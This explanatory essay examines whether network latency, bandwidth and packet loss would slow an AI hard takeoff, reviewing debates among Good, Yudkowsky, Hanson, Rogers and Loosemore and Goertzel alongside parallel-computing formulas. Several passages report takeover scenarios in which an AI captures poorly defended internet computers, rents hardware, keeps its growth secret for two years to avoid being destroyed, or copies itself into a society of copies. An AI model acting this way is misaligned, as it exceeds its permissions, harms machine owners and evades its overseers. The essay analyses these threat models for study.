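# Whether slow communication between machines would limit a hard takeoff

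## What is a hard takeoff, and why might communication between machines limit it?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence rises from roughly human level to far above it within hours to months, too fast for society to respond. Writers usually assume this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved systems continue the work. Recursive self-improvement would amount to a hard takeoff only if it were fast, and it could instead run for decades at a pace that governments and companies follow comfortably.

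A large AI runs on many processors at once, and those processors have to exchange results. Messages take time, links carry only so much data, and some messages never arrive. Critics of the hard takeoff argue that an AI that spread over many machines would therefore spend much of its time waiting for data to pass between them. Defenders of the hard takeoff have replied to this objection.

### Good's intelligence explosion

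The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He added that a machine that refused to design its own replacement could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". An AI that adds hardware also adds links between the old hardware and the new.

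Good called the ultraintelligent machine "largely a complicated communication system" and expected its parts to exchange a great deal of information. He reckoned that computers would soon have a speed advantage of perhaps a million times over the brain, but the human cortex has some five billion neurons working in parallel. He therefore concluded that the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units active at once, though he was not certain, since reliable components might need less parallelism than unreliable neurons. He suggested giving many of the units tiny radio transmitters whose range was short compared with the whole machine.

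Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had argued that machines in contact with one another would have an advantage over human committees, which rely on slow speech. He added that if the links between the machines were close enough, whether to call them one machine or several would be a purely verbal choice. He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and deciding to merge. He did not work out how close the links would need to be, and expected the machines to suggest the method themselves.

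### Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff"

Good put no duration on the explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made speed the centre of the argument in "Hard Takeoff", a 2008 essay from a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected as a book. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid takeoff.)

Yudkowsky began from a contrast between two kinds of growth. Let *y* stand for an AI's ability, *t* for time and *m* for a constant. If something of fixed ability does the improving, such as a team of human programmers who never get any better, progress is a straight line, *y* = *m*·*t*. If the AI does the improving, each gain feeds the next:

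dy/dt = *m*·*y*, which has the solution *y* = e^(*m*·*t*).

He compared the two processes to a bond whose owner either spends the interest or buys more bonds with it. If both processes start from an ability of 1 and *m* is 0.1 per month, then after five years ability reaches 7 with constant effort and about 400 with compounding.

The equation gives the shape of the growth curve, and *m* determines how fast ability grows along it. At 0.1 per month, ability doubles about every seven months; at 0.1 per hour, it doubles about every seven hours. If every round of improvement requires machines to wait for one another over a network, each round takes longer and *m* falls.

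Yudkowsky did not offer the exponential as a forecast. He expected real self-improvement either to run out of further gains quickly or to go much faster than anything in human experience, and he thought a pace in between was very unlikely. He also declined to calculate the trajectory because he thought real life would add jumps and bottlenecks that no model would capture. That caution is reasonable, but it leaves *m* without a value, so it is hard to say how large a bottleneck would have to be to matter.

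The essay also compares the speed of brains and computers. Neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's massive parallelism mostly makes up for its slowness. He suggested that a midsize computer cluster with the right design could do high-grade thinking step by step much faster than a human, even with less total computing power than a brain. This conflicts with Good's idea of an ultraparallel machine. Yudkowsky called his view a suspicion, and it concerns a cluster, meaning many processors in one building on a fast dedicated network.

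Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents computing power legally. Ten thousand times the hardware might speed up improvement only tenfold, but every later improvement would also run on all the new hardware, and the process could become self-sustaining, as a pile of uranium goes critical when more is added. He contrasted the brains of human ancestors, which grew fivefold in five million years, with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

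This sketch leaves out the links between the captured machines, but the same essay gives a reason to consider them. Yudkowsky wrote that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are no match for one superscientist who has read all their papers, and he pointed to the low bandwidth of words. Ten thousand captured computers might resemble either the superscientist or the thousand scientists.

### How fast counts as hard

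Estimates of the timescale vary. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the typical scenario as a rise from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, on very little computing power. Yudkowsky preferred to count in steps. In a December 2008 closing statement of his views, he noted that a 2 GHz processor can perform about 10^15 operations one after another in a week, and about 10^17 in two years. He added that his argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years.

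Hanson doubted the whole scenario. He estimated that it required one AI to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week, or some sixty doublings, one every three hours. Yudkowsky rejected that figure and expected some years of slower growth first. Hanson also had a more general doubt, because dozens of factors usually develop together and a runaway loop must be much stronger than everything that mutes it. Waiting on a network could be one such muting effect.

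Stretching a takeoff from one week to two years means slowing it about a hundredfold. In the exchange, Hanson suggested that this could change the outcome, because if the AI became visible after the first year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of, so the slowdown need not change the outcome.

### Latency, bandwidth, packet loss and serial depth

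Latency is the time even a very small message takes to travel from one machine to another. Engineers usually measure round-trip latency, which Microsoft defines as the time a packet of data takes to reach another point in the network and come back.

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. A film that takes an hour to download on one connection might take a minute on another with more bandwidth. More bandwidth makes large transfers faster but barely affects how long a one-word message takes to arrive.

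Packet loss is the share of data packets that never arrive. The sender must resend them, or the receiver must reconstruct them or do without. Similarly, when a bad telephone line drops a few words, the listener asks for a repeat or guesses from the rest of the sentence. Verizon's *IP Latency Statistics*, monthly measurements between major routers on the company's own network, put delivery across the Atlantic at 99.991% in October 2026, a loss of about one packet in 11,000. Verizon's satellite service lost about one in 500, with a round trip of 667 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). Such a connection would have slowed the merger at Good's summit conference.

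Packet loss and latency can change independently. Between August and October 2026, the round-trip time between Singapore and Sydney on Verizon's network rose from 93 to 176 milliseconds, while almost every packet still arrived.

The serial depth of a computation is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. It depends on the work, not on the network. For example, a cook has to mix a cake before baking it and bake it before icing it. Ten cooks can make ten cakes in an afternoon, but each cake still has to go through those steps in order. If consecutive steps in a chain happen on different machines, each handover requires one trip across the network.

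The communication delay depends on where the machines are. *Performance Hints* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2023), a guide by two Google engineers last updated in December 2025, lists rough delays for ordinary servers. The data rates inside a server come from *Performance Numbers Worth Knowing*; these are older values, and direct links between AI chips are much faster. The on-chip data rate is calculated for a processor core that reads 64 bytes from its nearest cache on each tick, at three billion ticks a second. Delays are round trips, except between a chip and its memory, where they are the time to fetch one item. The fourth column shows how many steps a 2 GHz processor could have taken during each delay.

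| Link | Typical delay | Typical data rate | Steps forgone at 2 GHz | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within a chip (core to cache) | 0.5–3 nanoseconds | about 200 GB/s per core | 1–6 | Dean and Ghemawat (delay) |
| Between chips in a server | 50 nanoseconds (processor to main memory) | 32–38 GB/s | 100 | Dean and Ghemawat; *Performance Numbers Worth Knowing* |
| Across a data centre | 50 microseconds | 12.5 GB/s (100 gigabits per second) | 100,000 | Dean and Ghemawat |
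| Between cities | 7 milliseconds within Britain; 70–74 between the eastern and western United States | 50 GB/s per private 400-gigabit port | 14–148 million | Microsoft (delay, June 2025); Microsoft (data rate) |
| Across an ocean | 70 milliseconds (Atlantic); 112 (Pacific) | depends on the share of a cable that a user owns or rents | 140–224 million | Verizon (October 2026) |

Independent measurements of delay on long network routes agree fairly well. Microsoft reports a median of 78 to 79 milliseconds between the eastern United States and southern England, and Verizon reports 70 milliseconds between New York and London. Dean and Ghemawat give 150 milliseconds for a packet to travel from California to the Netherlands and back.

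Delay increases by a factor of about 200 million from the top of the table to the bottom. The data rates vary far less, but comparing them is slightly misleading because a whole building may share one port. If ten thousand chips divided a 400-gigabit port equally, each would get 5 megabytes a second.

In Yudkowsky's week, a processor can take 10^15 steps, but a signal can make only about 8.6 million round trips across the Atlantic. Whether that severely limits a takeoff depends on how often the work requires sending data across.

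### Three settings

Arguments about takeoff often fail to distinguish between kinds of network. For example, Yudkowsky's essay describes an AI that grows by "eating the Internet" or by renting a bigger cloud. Captured home computers and rented data centres are very different places to run a program, and both differ from the cluster on which his AI started.

In **one cluster**, all the processors share a building, and a round trip between ordinary servers takes about 50 microseconds. Networks designed for AI are faster. Could a hard takeoff happen within one such building, and would even these short delays make the AI think much more slowly than its processors run?

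A company can link several data centres with dedicated fibre that it owns or rents, and reserve capacity on those lines. Microsoft says its network includes cables between New York and Dublin and between Tokyo and Portland, Oregon. It has also announced private 400-gigabit ports for 2026, which customers can combine into links of several terabits a second. A richer company can buy more bandwidth, but signals will still take time to travel between distant sites. Could data centres linked this way work on one problem nearly as well as a single building with the same number of chips?

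**Scattered machines on the public internet** have no private lines between them, and nobody reserves capacity for their traffic. Microsoft's *Optimize for internet traffic with Peering Service and the routing preference option* reports a thirty-day comparison in which average delays were lower on the company's own network than on the public internet, with a wider gap for traffic between continents. Microsoft sells the faster route, so it has an interest in the result, though the direction is what one would expect. Verizon's low packet-loss figures come from routers at major hubs and leave out the last stretch to a home or office. The owner of a captured computer may also switch it off at any moment. Could an AI spread over such machines work as one system, or only as many separate ones, and would either arrangement help the AI improve itself faster?

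## Who has argued that networks would slow a takeoff, and what was the reply?

Futurists have argued about AI on slow networks since at least 2001, mostly on mailing lists and forums. The most orderly exchange took place in 2011 and began with a list of things that might hold back an intelligence explosion.

### Sandberg's list and the 2011 reply

On 17 January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held a workshop on the intelligence explosion. Two days later, Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, wrote to the Extropy mailing list that he was struck by how confident some participants were. Some expected AI self-improvement to outpace society and leave a single winner, while others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligent AIs to emerge. Sandberg asked what would limit the speed most and listed seven candidates: economic growth,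 available investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware supply and demand, bandwidth, and "lightspeed lags". A lightspeed lag is the minimum communication delay over a given distance, set by the speed of light.

Sandberg raised this as a question and did not say that networks would be the bottleneck. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) had already sketched how physics limits communication inside enormous artificial minds. In a later paper on the consequences of faster computing, Sandberg (2018) judged that communication had already reached its physical speed limits, but that bandwidth would probably still improve a good deal.

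In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel considered each of Sandberg's factors and concluded that none was likely to be a serious obstacle. They assumed an AI as capable as the best human scientists and able to understand its own design. They defined an explosion as a rise from that level to roughly 100 or 1,000 times the human level.

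They treated bandwidth between AIs separately from bandwidth inside one AI. Between AIs, they thought a shortage would be noticeable only if some AIs ran out of useful work and sat idle until a channel came free. They called this "profoundly unlikely" because research on intelligence has many parts that different AIs can pursue separately.

Loosemore and Goertzel were more concerned about bandwidth inside a single AI. If every element of an AI's working memory must connect to every other, ten elements need 45 connections, a hundred need 4,950, and a thousand need nearly half a million, so the wiring soon becomes the main difficulty in enlarging the memory. They accepted that such a limit could restrict how deeply an AI thinks, but replied that the AI could think faster first. Since neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond, they expected speed to rise by several factors of ten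 before bandwidth became a limit.

Loosemore and Goertzel gave much the same answer on lightspeed lags. Evolution had to build brains from fluid-filled cells, and they estimated, conservatively in their view, that the same design in silicon and copper would run 1,000 times faster. Lightspeed lags could prevent this speedup only if electronic versions of the brain's design reached the lightspeed limit almost as soon as they outpaced the biological one. Loosemore and Goertzel thought that would be an implausible coincidence.

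This is a good argument about a compact machine, but it does not carry over to scattered machines. A brain sped up 1,000 times would exchange signals every microsecond, and light travels 300 metres in that time, so the parts could sit in one large building. By Verizon's figures, a message takes about 35 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic one way, and biological neurons could exchange signals 35 times in that time. Loosemore and Goertzel themselves acknowledged that lags could be a serious problem if the parts were far enough apart and had a great deal of data to exchange.

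They were also willing to call a climb to 1,000 times the human level an explosion of sorts, even if it took a century. Their conclusion would therefore still hold if a slow network stretched a takeoff from months to decades, although the takeoff would no longer be hard.

When Loosemore and Goertzel republished the essay as a book chapter in 2012, the futurist Peter Bishop added a comment noting that the early part of the chapter treats the AI that starts the explosion as a single machine, perhaps a huge supercomputer. Bishop thought AIs would more probably work in teams, as human researchers do, and he called the choice between one machine and a set of communicating machines an important assumption. Loosemore and Goertzel did rely on teams, describing copying as one of the most significant mechanisms behind an explosion because an AI that had become a world expert could be cloned into an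 instant community of collaborators. Their case therefore depends heavily on the claim that such a community can divide its research into separate parts, which they supported with a single sentence about how many things there are to improve.

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate the risks of AI, criticized the essay's brief treatment of software complexity but did not challenge its answer on bandwidth.

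### Rogers and Yudkowsky in 2001

Members of an earlier version of Sandberg's mailing list had discussed the network problem in much more detail. In May 2001, Spike Jones, a member, asked whether the computers of the day could support a fast takeoff even if somebody wrote a seed AI, an AI that can improve its own design. Yudkowsky replied that the poorly defended computers on the internet already had enough power. Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, was baffled that so many well-informed people accepted this.

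James Rogers objected that captured computers are worthless if they cannot work together. He wrote that most programs, including essentially every plausible design for an AI, would run more slowly when spread over the internet. As evidence, he argued that manufacturers would have designed chips differently over the previous ten or twenty years if loosely connected processors could do this kind of work. He did think an AI could grow by adding machines very close by, and he considered an AI in a basement, unable to take over the internet, far more realistic for the next several years.

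Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI would handle code much better than people do. He imagined creatures, evolved to write software, who thought eyesight was impossible because it requires turning trillions of photons into a model of moving objects. If humans can write distributed programs at all, he reasoned, then a mature AI that grew up on a cluster should adapt to the internet fairly easily. Like Rogers, he would not want to develop an AI on the internet from the start.

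Rogers thought this missed the point. He argued that adding machines to a distributed system speeds it up at first but eventually slows it down, and that with slow links the slowdown starts at fewer machines. An AI might therefore adapt to the internet as well as possible and still be less capable there than on its original cluster. A seed AI could calculate this in advance and would then have no reason to spread. Rogers also asked how greater intelligence could help against limits that anyone can prove with pencil and paper.

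Yudkowsky replied that the AI would reorganise by sending out many independent packages of work and collecting the results a second, a minute or an hour later. He conceded that this would not enlarge the AI's biggest fast thought, but said it could have large, very slow thoughts or a huge number of small, fast ones.

Yudkowsky expressed the difficulty as a ratio, which he called S:

S = (time for a message to pass between two elements) / (time for one tick of an element's clock).

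In the brain, he wrote, S is about 1. On the internet it would be enormous, and pieces of the mind would be out of touch with one another for millions, billions or even trillions of ticks. At 2 GHz a trillion ticks last about eight minutes. His point was that S measures only how isolated the pieces are, and that nobody could say how much this isolation would harm the AI's thinking. The figures for modern networks support him to a degree. With a round trip of 50 microseconds, two servers in the same data centre have an S of about 50,000, so even a cluster of the kind Rogers favoured is nowhere near the brain's ratio. A high S cannot by itself show that a network is useless. (Cannell, in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, later compared delay with the speed of thought in a similar way.)

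Rogers answered that many algorithms have no version that works on a loose network. He wrote that such a system can have only two of scalability, integrity and stability. He thought an AI needed integrity and stability (roughly, keeping its data correct and continuing to run), which left very little room for growth. He said theorems supported this but did not name them.

Rogers also suggested that a task that took an AI a day on a basement cluster might take years over the internet, which is the only estimate in the debate of the size of the effect. If "years" means two, the slowdown is a factor of 730, and a takeoff that would have lasted a week would last fourteen years. However, Rogers showed no calculation, and the factor would apply to a whole takeoff only if all of the work ran over the internet. He expected an AI that grew over the internet to lose out to one on better-engineered machines,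 probably without anyone noticing.

### Can the AI move some of its work elsewhere?

By this point the two men disagreed mainly about what an AI is. Yudkowsky thought Rogers was picturing one big algorithm, such as a large neural network. He expected a real AI to be a system of many components, and if one of them ran badly over the internet, the AI could rewrite it with a different algorithm. He accepted that part of the AI's mind would have to stay in one place while the rest spread out, because some thoughts involve many operations on a wide body of data, and nobody can predict which operations will need to communicate at any moment.

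Rogers replied that an organised set of algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the distinction made no difference. He believed that any AI's data would have to be strongly interdependent, and that this interdependence makes a program hard to distribute. He also cited Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that cannot be divided limits how much extra machines can speed up the whole. He argued that an AI could send to other machines only work that was almost completely separate from its core, and that such work would have almost no effect on the core.

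The last step in Rogers's argument is the weakest, because separate work can still matter a great deal. A chemist might send samples to ten laboratories that have no contact with one another, and the ten results could decide what the chemist does for the next year. Rogers was more convincing when he added that sending data to distant machines has its own overhead, because the system then has to keep the copies consistent.

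Later work also weakened one of his examples, protein folding, which he had described as arguably intractable even with the power of every computer on the internet. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the structures of many proteins to nearly experimental accuracy by learning from known structures instead of simulating the folding. AlphaFold ran in data centres, so it is not evidence about slow networks, but it shows that a change of method can get around a limit that seemed to be about computing power. Yudkowsky was counting on this sort of workaround.

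Goertzel (2001), who was then building an AI system called Webmind, tried to sort mental work by whether it could be distributed over the internet. He thought that conversation, perception and action in real time needed a supercomputer or a powerful cluster, as did some logical thinking that has to proceed quickly from one step to the next. He thought a great deal of other work could be distributed very well. Remote machines with a constant fast connection could evolve populations of candidate procedures and contact a central server to test each one. Even machines on modems could analyse log files to look for better settings. His group had designed a framework for this, Webworld, but had only crudely prototyped it, so his classification rested more on design work than on results.

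The programmer Hal Finney (2001) thought that nobody yet knew whether a mind could run efficiently on something like the internet. But if an AI needed the internet's resources to become superhuman, and had to be superhuman before it could redesign itself to use them, he argued, it would be stuck. He also gave a reply, which he credited to Yudkowsky, that the AI would need to be superhuman only at designing software and could be mediocre at everything else.

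Yudkowsky doubted that the AI would need the internet at all, because he expected software to be the main constraint. As the software improved, an AI might first become able to take off using the whole internet. A month or two later it could do so on the fastest supercomputer, and after another month or two on whatever hardware its makers had used to develop it. On this view, slow links could delay a takeoff by a few months at most. But he accepted that if the AI needed more hardware and could not use the internet, there would be no takeoff until someone could buy a big enough supercomputer.

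Others questioned how long Rogers's description of the internet would stay true. Marlow (2001) objected that the argument assumed the landlines and computers of the day, and asked what would stop someone from linking a number of basement clusters. Eugen Leitl (2001), in *AIs on the Internut*, agreed with Rogers about the internet of the time. He added that it branched out from a backbone like a tree, while a mind would need dense local connections and a few long ones. He thought that optical networks and more adaptable chips might change this in several decades. Bandwidth has grown enormously since 2001, but signals still have to travel the same distance across the Atlantic.

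### One mind or many

Rogers and Yudkowsky mostly argued about a single AI spread across many machines. Wasley (2001) doubted that the internet would ever house "*an* AI or *the* AI", and expected it to host several independent intelligent systems with different roles. Goertzel suspected that the human distinction between an individual and a society might not apply. In a passage Wasley quoted, he guessed that AI minds on the net would be less individual than human minds but would not merge into a single whole. Good had already said that calling closely linked machines one machine or several was a matter of wording. The distinction matters in practice when links are slow, because a society can tolerate delays that would cripple a single train of thought.

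Bugmaster, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, similarly suggested that all distributed systems suffer from diminishing returns. In this view, the overhead of control and network delay grows faster than the number of processors and eventually outweighs what new processors contribute. The first reply was that cities are a counterexample, since they become more productive per person as they grow.

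Cities are an awkward example for defenders of a hard takeoff, because a city brings people close together. Scattered machines are more like a research field whose members live on different continents. Still, Bugmaster's rule is too general. If a huge database has a directory in which each server can point to a thousand others, three steps are enough to find any of a billion machines. Such a system can grow for a very long time before the overhead overwhelms it, because each request is independent of the rest. Rogers and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether an AI's thinking can take that form.

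Some defenders of a hard takeoff on the forum granted that splitting one computation over many machines is hard, but answered that an AI could instead copy itself and become a civilisation. They pointed out that human organisations already achieve a great deal through speech and writing, which carry far less information than an internet connection. Critics replied that faster communication would not make an organisation proportionally more effective, and that captured computers help only with problems that can be divided well among machines.

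Nobody in these exchanges discussed packet loss. The critics wrote about delay, bandwidth and overhead, and Rogers's remarks on integrity and stability came closest to the question of what happens when messages fail to arrive.

### The argument as five premises

Nobody in the debate set the whole objection out in order. Its parts fit together as follows:

1. A hard takeoff needs more hardware than one site holds.
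2. Slow links join the hardware at different sites.
3. The work of self-improvement, as it is usually done, requires frequent exchange between the machines.
4. Neither the AI nor its makers can reorganise the work so that it needs much less exchange.
5. The resulting delay is large beside the other delays in the self-improvement loop.

If all five are true, communication will slow the takeoff considerably. A defender of the hard takeoff has to refute only one, and different defenders have disputed different ones.

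| Reply | Who gave it | Premise denied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better software will soon make the original hardware sufficient | Yudkowsky | 1 |
| The AI can first run the same design on faster components in one place | Loosemore and Goertzel | 1 |
| People can link clusters, and networks will improve | Marlow; Leitl, as a possibility for later decades | 2 |
| Research divides into parts that separate AIs can pursue alone | Loosemore and Goertzel | 3 |
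| The AI can rewrite components that run badly over a network | Yudkowsky | 4 |
| The AI can become a society of copies | LessWrong commenters | 4 |

The replies to premise 4 concede part of the critics' argument. Yudkowsky's AI keeps some of its thinking on a cluster, and a society of copies does not make any one mind larger. Either would be enough for a hard takeoff only if self-improvement does not depend mainly on thinking that has to stay in one place. Finney's problem also connects premise 4 with premise 1, because even an AI that could in principle reorganise itself would have to become clever enough to do so on the hardware it already had.

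Premise 5 received the least attention, although the conclusion depends on how large the slowdown would be. If waiting for the network doubled the length of every round of improvement, a one-month takeoff would take two months, and society would hardly notice the difference. Rogers's factor of several hundred would matter much more. The effect also depends on what other delays there are. Loosemore and Goertzel separately discussed physical experiments that might take a fixed time however many researchers worked on them. If each round had to wait weeks for such an experiment, a few extra hours of data transfer would add very little. Premise 5 would then be false, though the experiments might still make the takeoff slow.

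## How much do delay, bandwidth and packet loss slow a shared computation?

Rogers showed no calculation for his estimate of the slowdown, but engineers have long used simple formulas for this kind of problem. With realistic numbers, the formulas give slowdowns ranging from far below 1% to several thousand times. The result depends mostly on how often the machines exchange data and how much they send each time.

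### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Take a job that needs time *T* on one machine. Let *σ* (sigma) be the share of that time that goes to work nobody can divide, and let *N* be the number of machines. On *N* machines the indivisible part still takes *σT*, and the rest takes (1 − *σ*)*T*/*N*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / (*σ* + (1 − *σ*)/*N*)

As *N* grows, the speedup approaches 1/*σ*. If 5% of the job can't be divided among machines, 100 machines make it about 17 times faster, 1,000 make it 19.6 times faster, and no number can make it more than 20 times faster. With the same 5% limit, a round of AI development that would take thirty days on one machine would take at least a day and a half on any number of machines.

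Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the argument without equations in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). He estimated that 40% of the instructions in ordinary use went to data housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that parallel machines could run at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential one.

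*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs were three physics simulations at Sandia National Laboratories, in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was serial. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200 for those shares.

Gustafson's explanation was that people with more processors rarely run the same problem faster. They run a bigger problem, such as a more detailed simulation, in about the same time. The parallel part of the work grows with the problem, while serial parts such as loading the program hardly grow at all. If *s* is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, then

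scaled speedup = *N* − (*N* − 1)·*s*

The two formulas agree once *σ* and *s* refer to the same job. An hour's run on 1,024 processors with *s* = 0.4% contains about 14 seconds of serial work. One processor would need about 1,020 hours for the same job, and 14 seconds is about four millionths of that. With this value for *σ*, Amdahl's law also gives a speedup of about 1,020.

Amdahl's limit therefore applies to an AI that needs one particular result sooner. An AI that uses its extra machines to train a larger model or test more ideas in the same time is closer to Gustafson's case. Rogers's argument from Amdahl's law is much stronger for the first AI than for the second.

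### Why adding machines can slow a job down

Both formulas treat communication as free. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analysed a formula that includes a cost for it, which he calls the universal scalability law:

speedup = *N* / (1 + *σ*(*N* − 1) + *κN*(*N* − 1))

Here *κ* (kappa) measures the cost of keeping the machines' data consistent. Suppose every machine has to exchange data with every other. Each has *N* − 1 partners, so the time it spends on exchanges grows with *N*, while its share of the useful work shrinks. The total time is

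*T*/*N* + *σT*(*N* − 1)/*N* + *κT*(*N* − 1)

and dividing *T* by this sum gives Gunther's law. With *κ* = 0 it becomes Amdahl's law. With any larger *κ* the speedup rises to a peak at *N* = √((1 − *σ*)/*κ*) machines and then falls.

For example, if *σ* is 5% and *κ* is 0.0001, speed peaks at about 97 machines, which do the job 14 times faster than one. A thousand machines are less than seven times faster than one, and ten thousand take slightly longer than a single machine. If a worse network makes *κ* a hundred times larger, the peak drops to about ten machines and a speedup of four. Rogers described this pattern in 2001. Gunther compares the effect to Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

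How far this applies to an AI depends on *κ*, which varies with the program as well as the network. Gunther lists parallel text search among the tasks with *κ* = 0, and online reservation systems, where everybody edits the same records, among the worst cases. The law also assumes that every machine exchanges data directly with every other, which programmers can often avoid.

A job that would take a million seconds on one machine would take ten seconds of computing if split evenly across 100,000 machines, but the machines must then combine their results. If each machine contacts all the others one after another, at a tenth of a second each, the exchange takes almost three hours. If the machines instead use the same network to combine results in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on, 17 rounds are enough, and the exchange takes less than two seconds.

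### The cost of one message

Engineers usually estimate the time to send a message as

time = *α* + *n*·*β*

Thakur, Rabenseifner and Gropp, in *Optimization of Collective Communication Operations in MPICH*, model the time to send a message as *α* + *nβ*, where *α* is the latency, which is the same for messages of any size, *n* is the number of bytes in the message and *β* is the transfer time per byte. Since *β* is one divided by the bandwidth, *nβ* is the message's size divided by the bandwidth.

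The two terms are equal when *n* = *α*/*β*. Latency takes up most of the sending time for any smaller message, so even unlimited bandwidth would cut that time by less than half. The threshold is 1.75 gigabytes for a transatlantic link with a one-way delay of 35 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, and 625 kilobytes for a home connection with a delay of 50 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 100 megabits per second.

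Latency can waste a lot of computing time even inside a supercomputer. *Parallel Sparse and Data-Sparse Factorization-based Linear Solvers* (2026) gives a latency of 1.7 microseconds for Perlmutter, a machine at the American research centre NERSC. In that time, a processor running a typical solver of this kind could do about 170,000 arithmetic operations. Adding one more number to a message takes only as long as about 30 operations. Sending a thousand numbers separately would therefore take as long as 170 million operations, and sending them in one message as long as about 200,000, so programmers try to send a few long messages instead of many short ones.

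*SignMuon* (2026) points out that compressing the data shortens only the second term, the time that depends on the number of bytes sent, so the total time does not fall in proportion to the amount of data.

The formula leaves out congestion, but its predictions are accurate on dedicated hardware. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) found average errors of 3% to 5% for two ways of combining data, in tests on eight Nvidia processors in one rented server. Predictions would be less accurate for the public internet, where other people's traffic changes from minute to minute.

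### All-reduce

In an all-reduce, every machine contributes numbers and receives the sum or average of them all. The operation was common long before modern AI. Thakur and colleagues cite a five-year study of a Cray supercomputer in Stuttgart, in which all-reduce and a closely related operation took up more than 40% of the time programs spent in the standard communication library.

Companies train large AI models in much the same way. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. It then calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter indicating how to adjust it. An all-reduce combines the gradients, every machine makes the same adjustment, and the next step begins.

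Patarasuk and Yuan prove in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations* that combining one number from each of *N* machines and giving every machine the result takes at least 2(*N* − 1) transfers, for example *N* − 1 to collect the numbers and *N* − 1 to send out the total. Even if the machines share this load equally, each must send 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times its own data, which is close to twice the data when *N* is large. The proof assumes that the numbers are independent and uncompressed. Training methods that reduce the traffic get around the limit by changing what the machines send or how often they send it.

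Patarasuk and Yuan also describe a method that reaches the limit. The machines form a ring and cut their data into *N* pieces. In each round, every machine passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After *N* − 1 rounds each machine holds one finished piece, and another *N* − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces to everybody. The time is

2(*N* − 1)·*α* + 2((*N* − 1)/*N*)·*n*·*β*

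*Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) uses the same formula for the ring method in NCCL, Nvidia's communication library.

The ring sends as little data as possible but needs many rounds. Another method, recursive doubling, sends the same amount of data in 2·log₂*N* rounds by having machines exchange data with partners at distances of one, two, four and so on. With 1,024 machines, the ring needs 2,046 rounds and doubling needs 20. At 50 milliseconds a round, latency alone takes 102 seconds for the ring and one second for doubling. According to *SHORTCUT* (2025), this advantage has led large training projects to adopt recursive doubling. Its drawback is that exchanges between distant partners may congest the links they share, a problem Patarasuk and Yuan designed the ring to avoid.

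### Waiting for the slowest machine

An all-reduce, the exchange that combines results from every machine, cannot finish until the last machine has contributed. In synchronous training, a step therefore takes as long as the slowest machine's computation plus the exchange, so one slow machine delays all the others, however many there are.

If each machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling during a step, and the stalls are independent, a group of 100 machines completes 90% of its steps without a stall. That share falls to 37% for 1,000 machines and nearly zero for 10,000.

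Real clusters do not follow this pattern exactly. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,079 training jobs, each using at least 128 processors, that ran at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, between January and May 2024. It simulated how long each job would have taken if all the machines had kept pace. It found that 42.5% of the jobs took at least 10% longer than that, and the worst wasted 45% of their computing resources. Bigger jobs were not slowed more. The delays usually persisted from step to step, and common causes were an uneven division of the work and pauses while the software cleared its memory.

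Slow computation caused more of these delays than slow communication. This is only weak evidence that networks don't slow training, because ByteDance had deliberately given the cluster more network capacity than it needed. The delays do show that synchronous work loses time to waiting even when the network is excellent. The losses would presumably be much larger on scattered home computers, which differ in speed and which their owners also use for other things. Asynchronous training avoids the wait, but Lin and colleagues note that companies rarely use it because they worry about the accuracy of the resulting model.

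### Packet loss

With the internet's traditional software, a link that loses 1% of its packets can lose far more than 1% of its capacity.

Most programs send data through TCP, a protocol that numbers the packets, waits for the receiver to acknowledge them and resends any that go missing. To avoid flooding the network, classic TCP limits how many packets can be in transit at once. This limit, called the window, grows by one packet per round trip and halves after a loss, which TCP treats as a sign of congestion.

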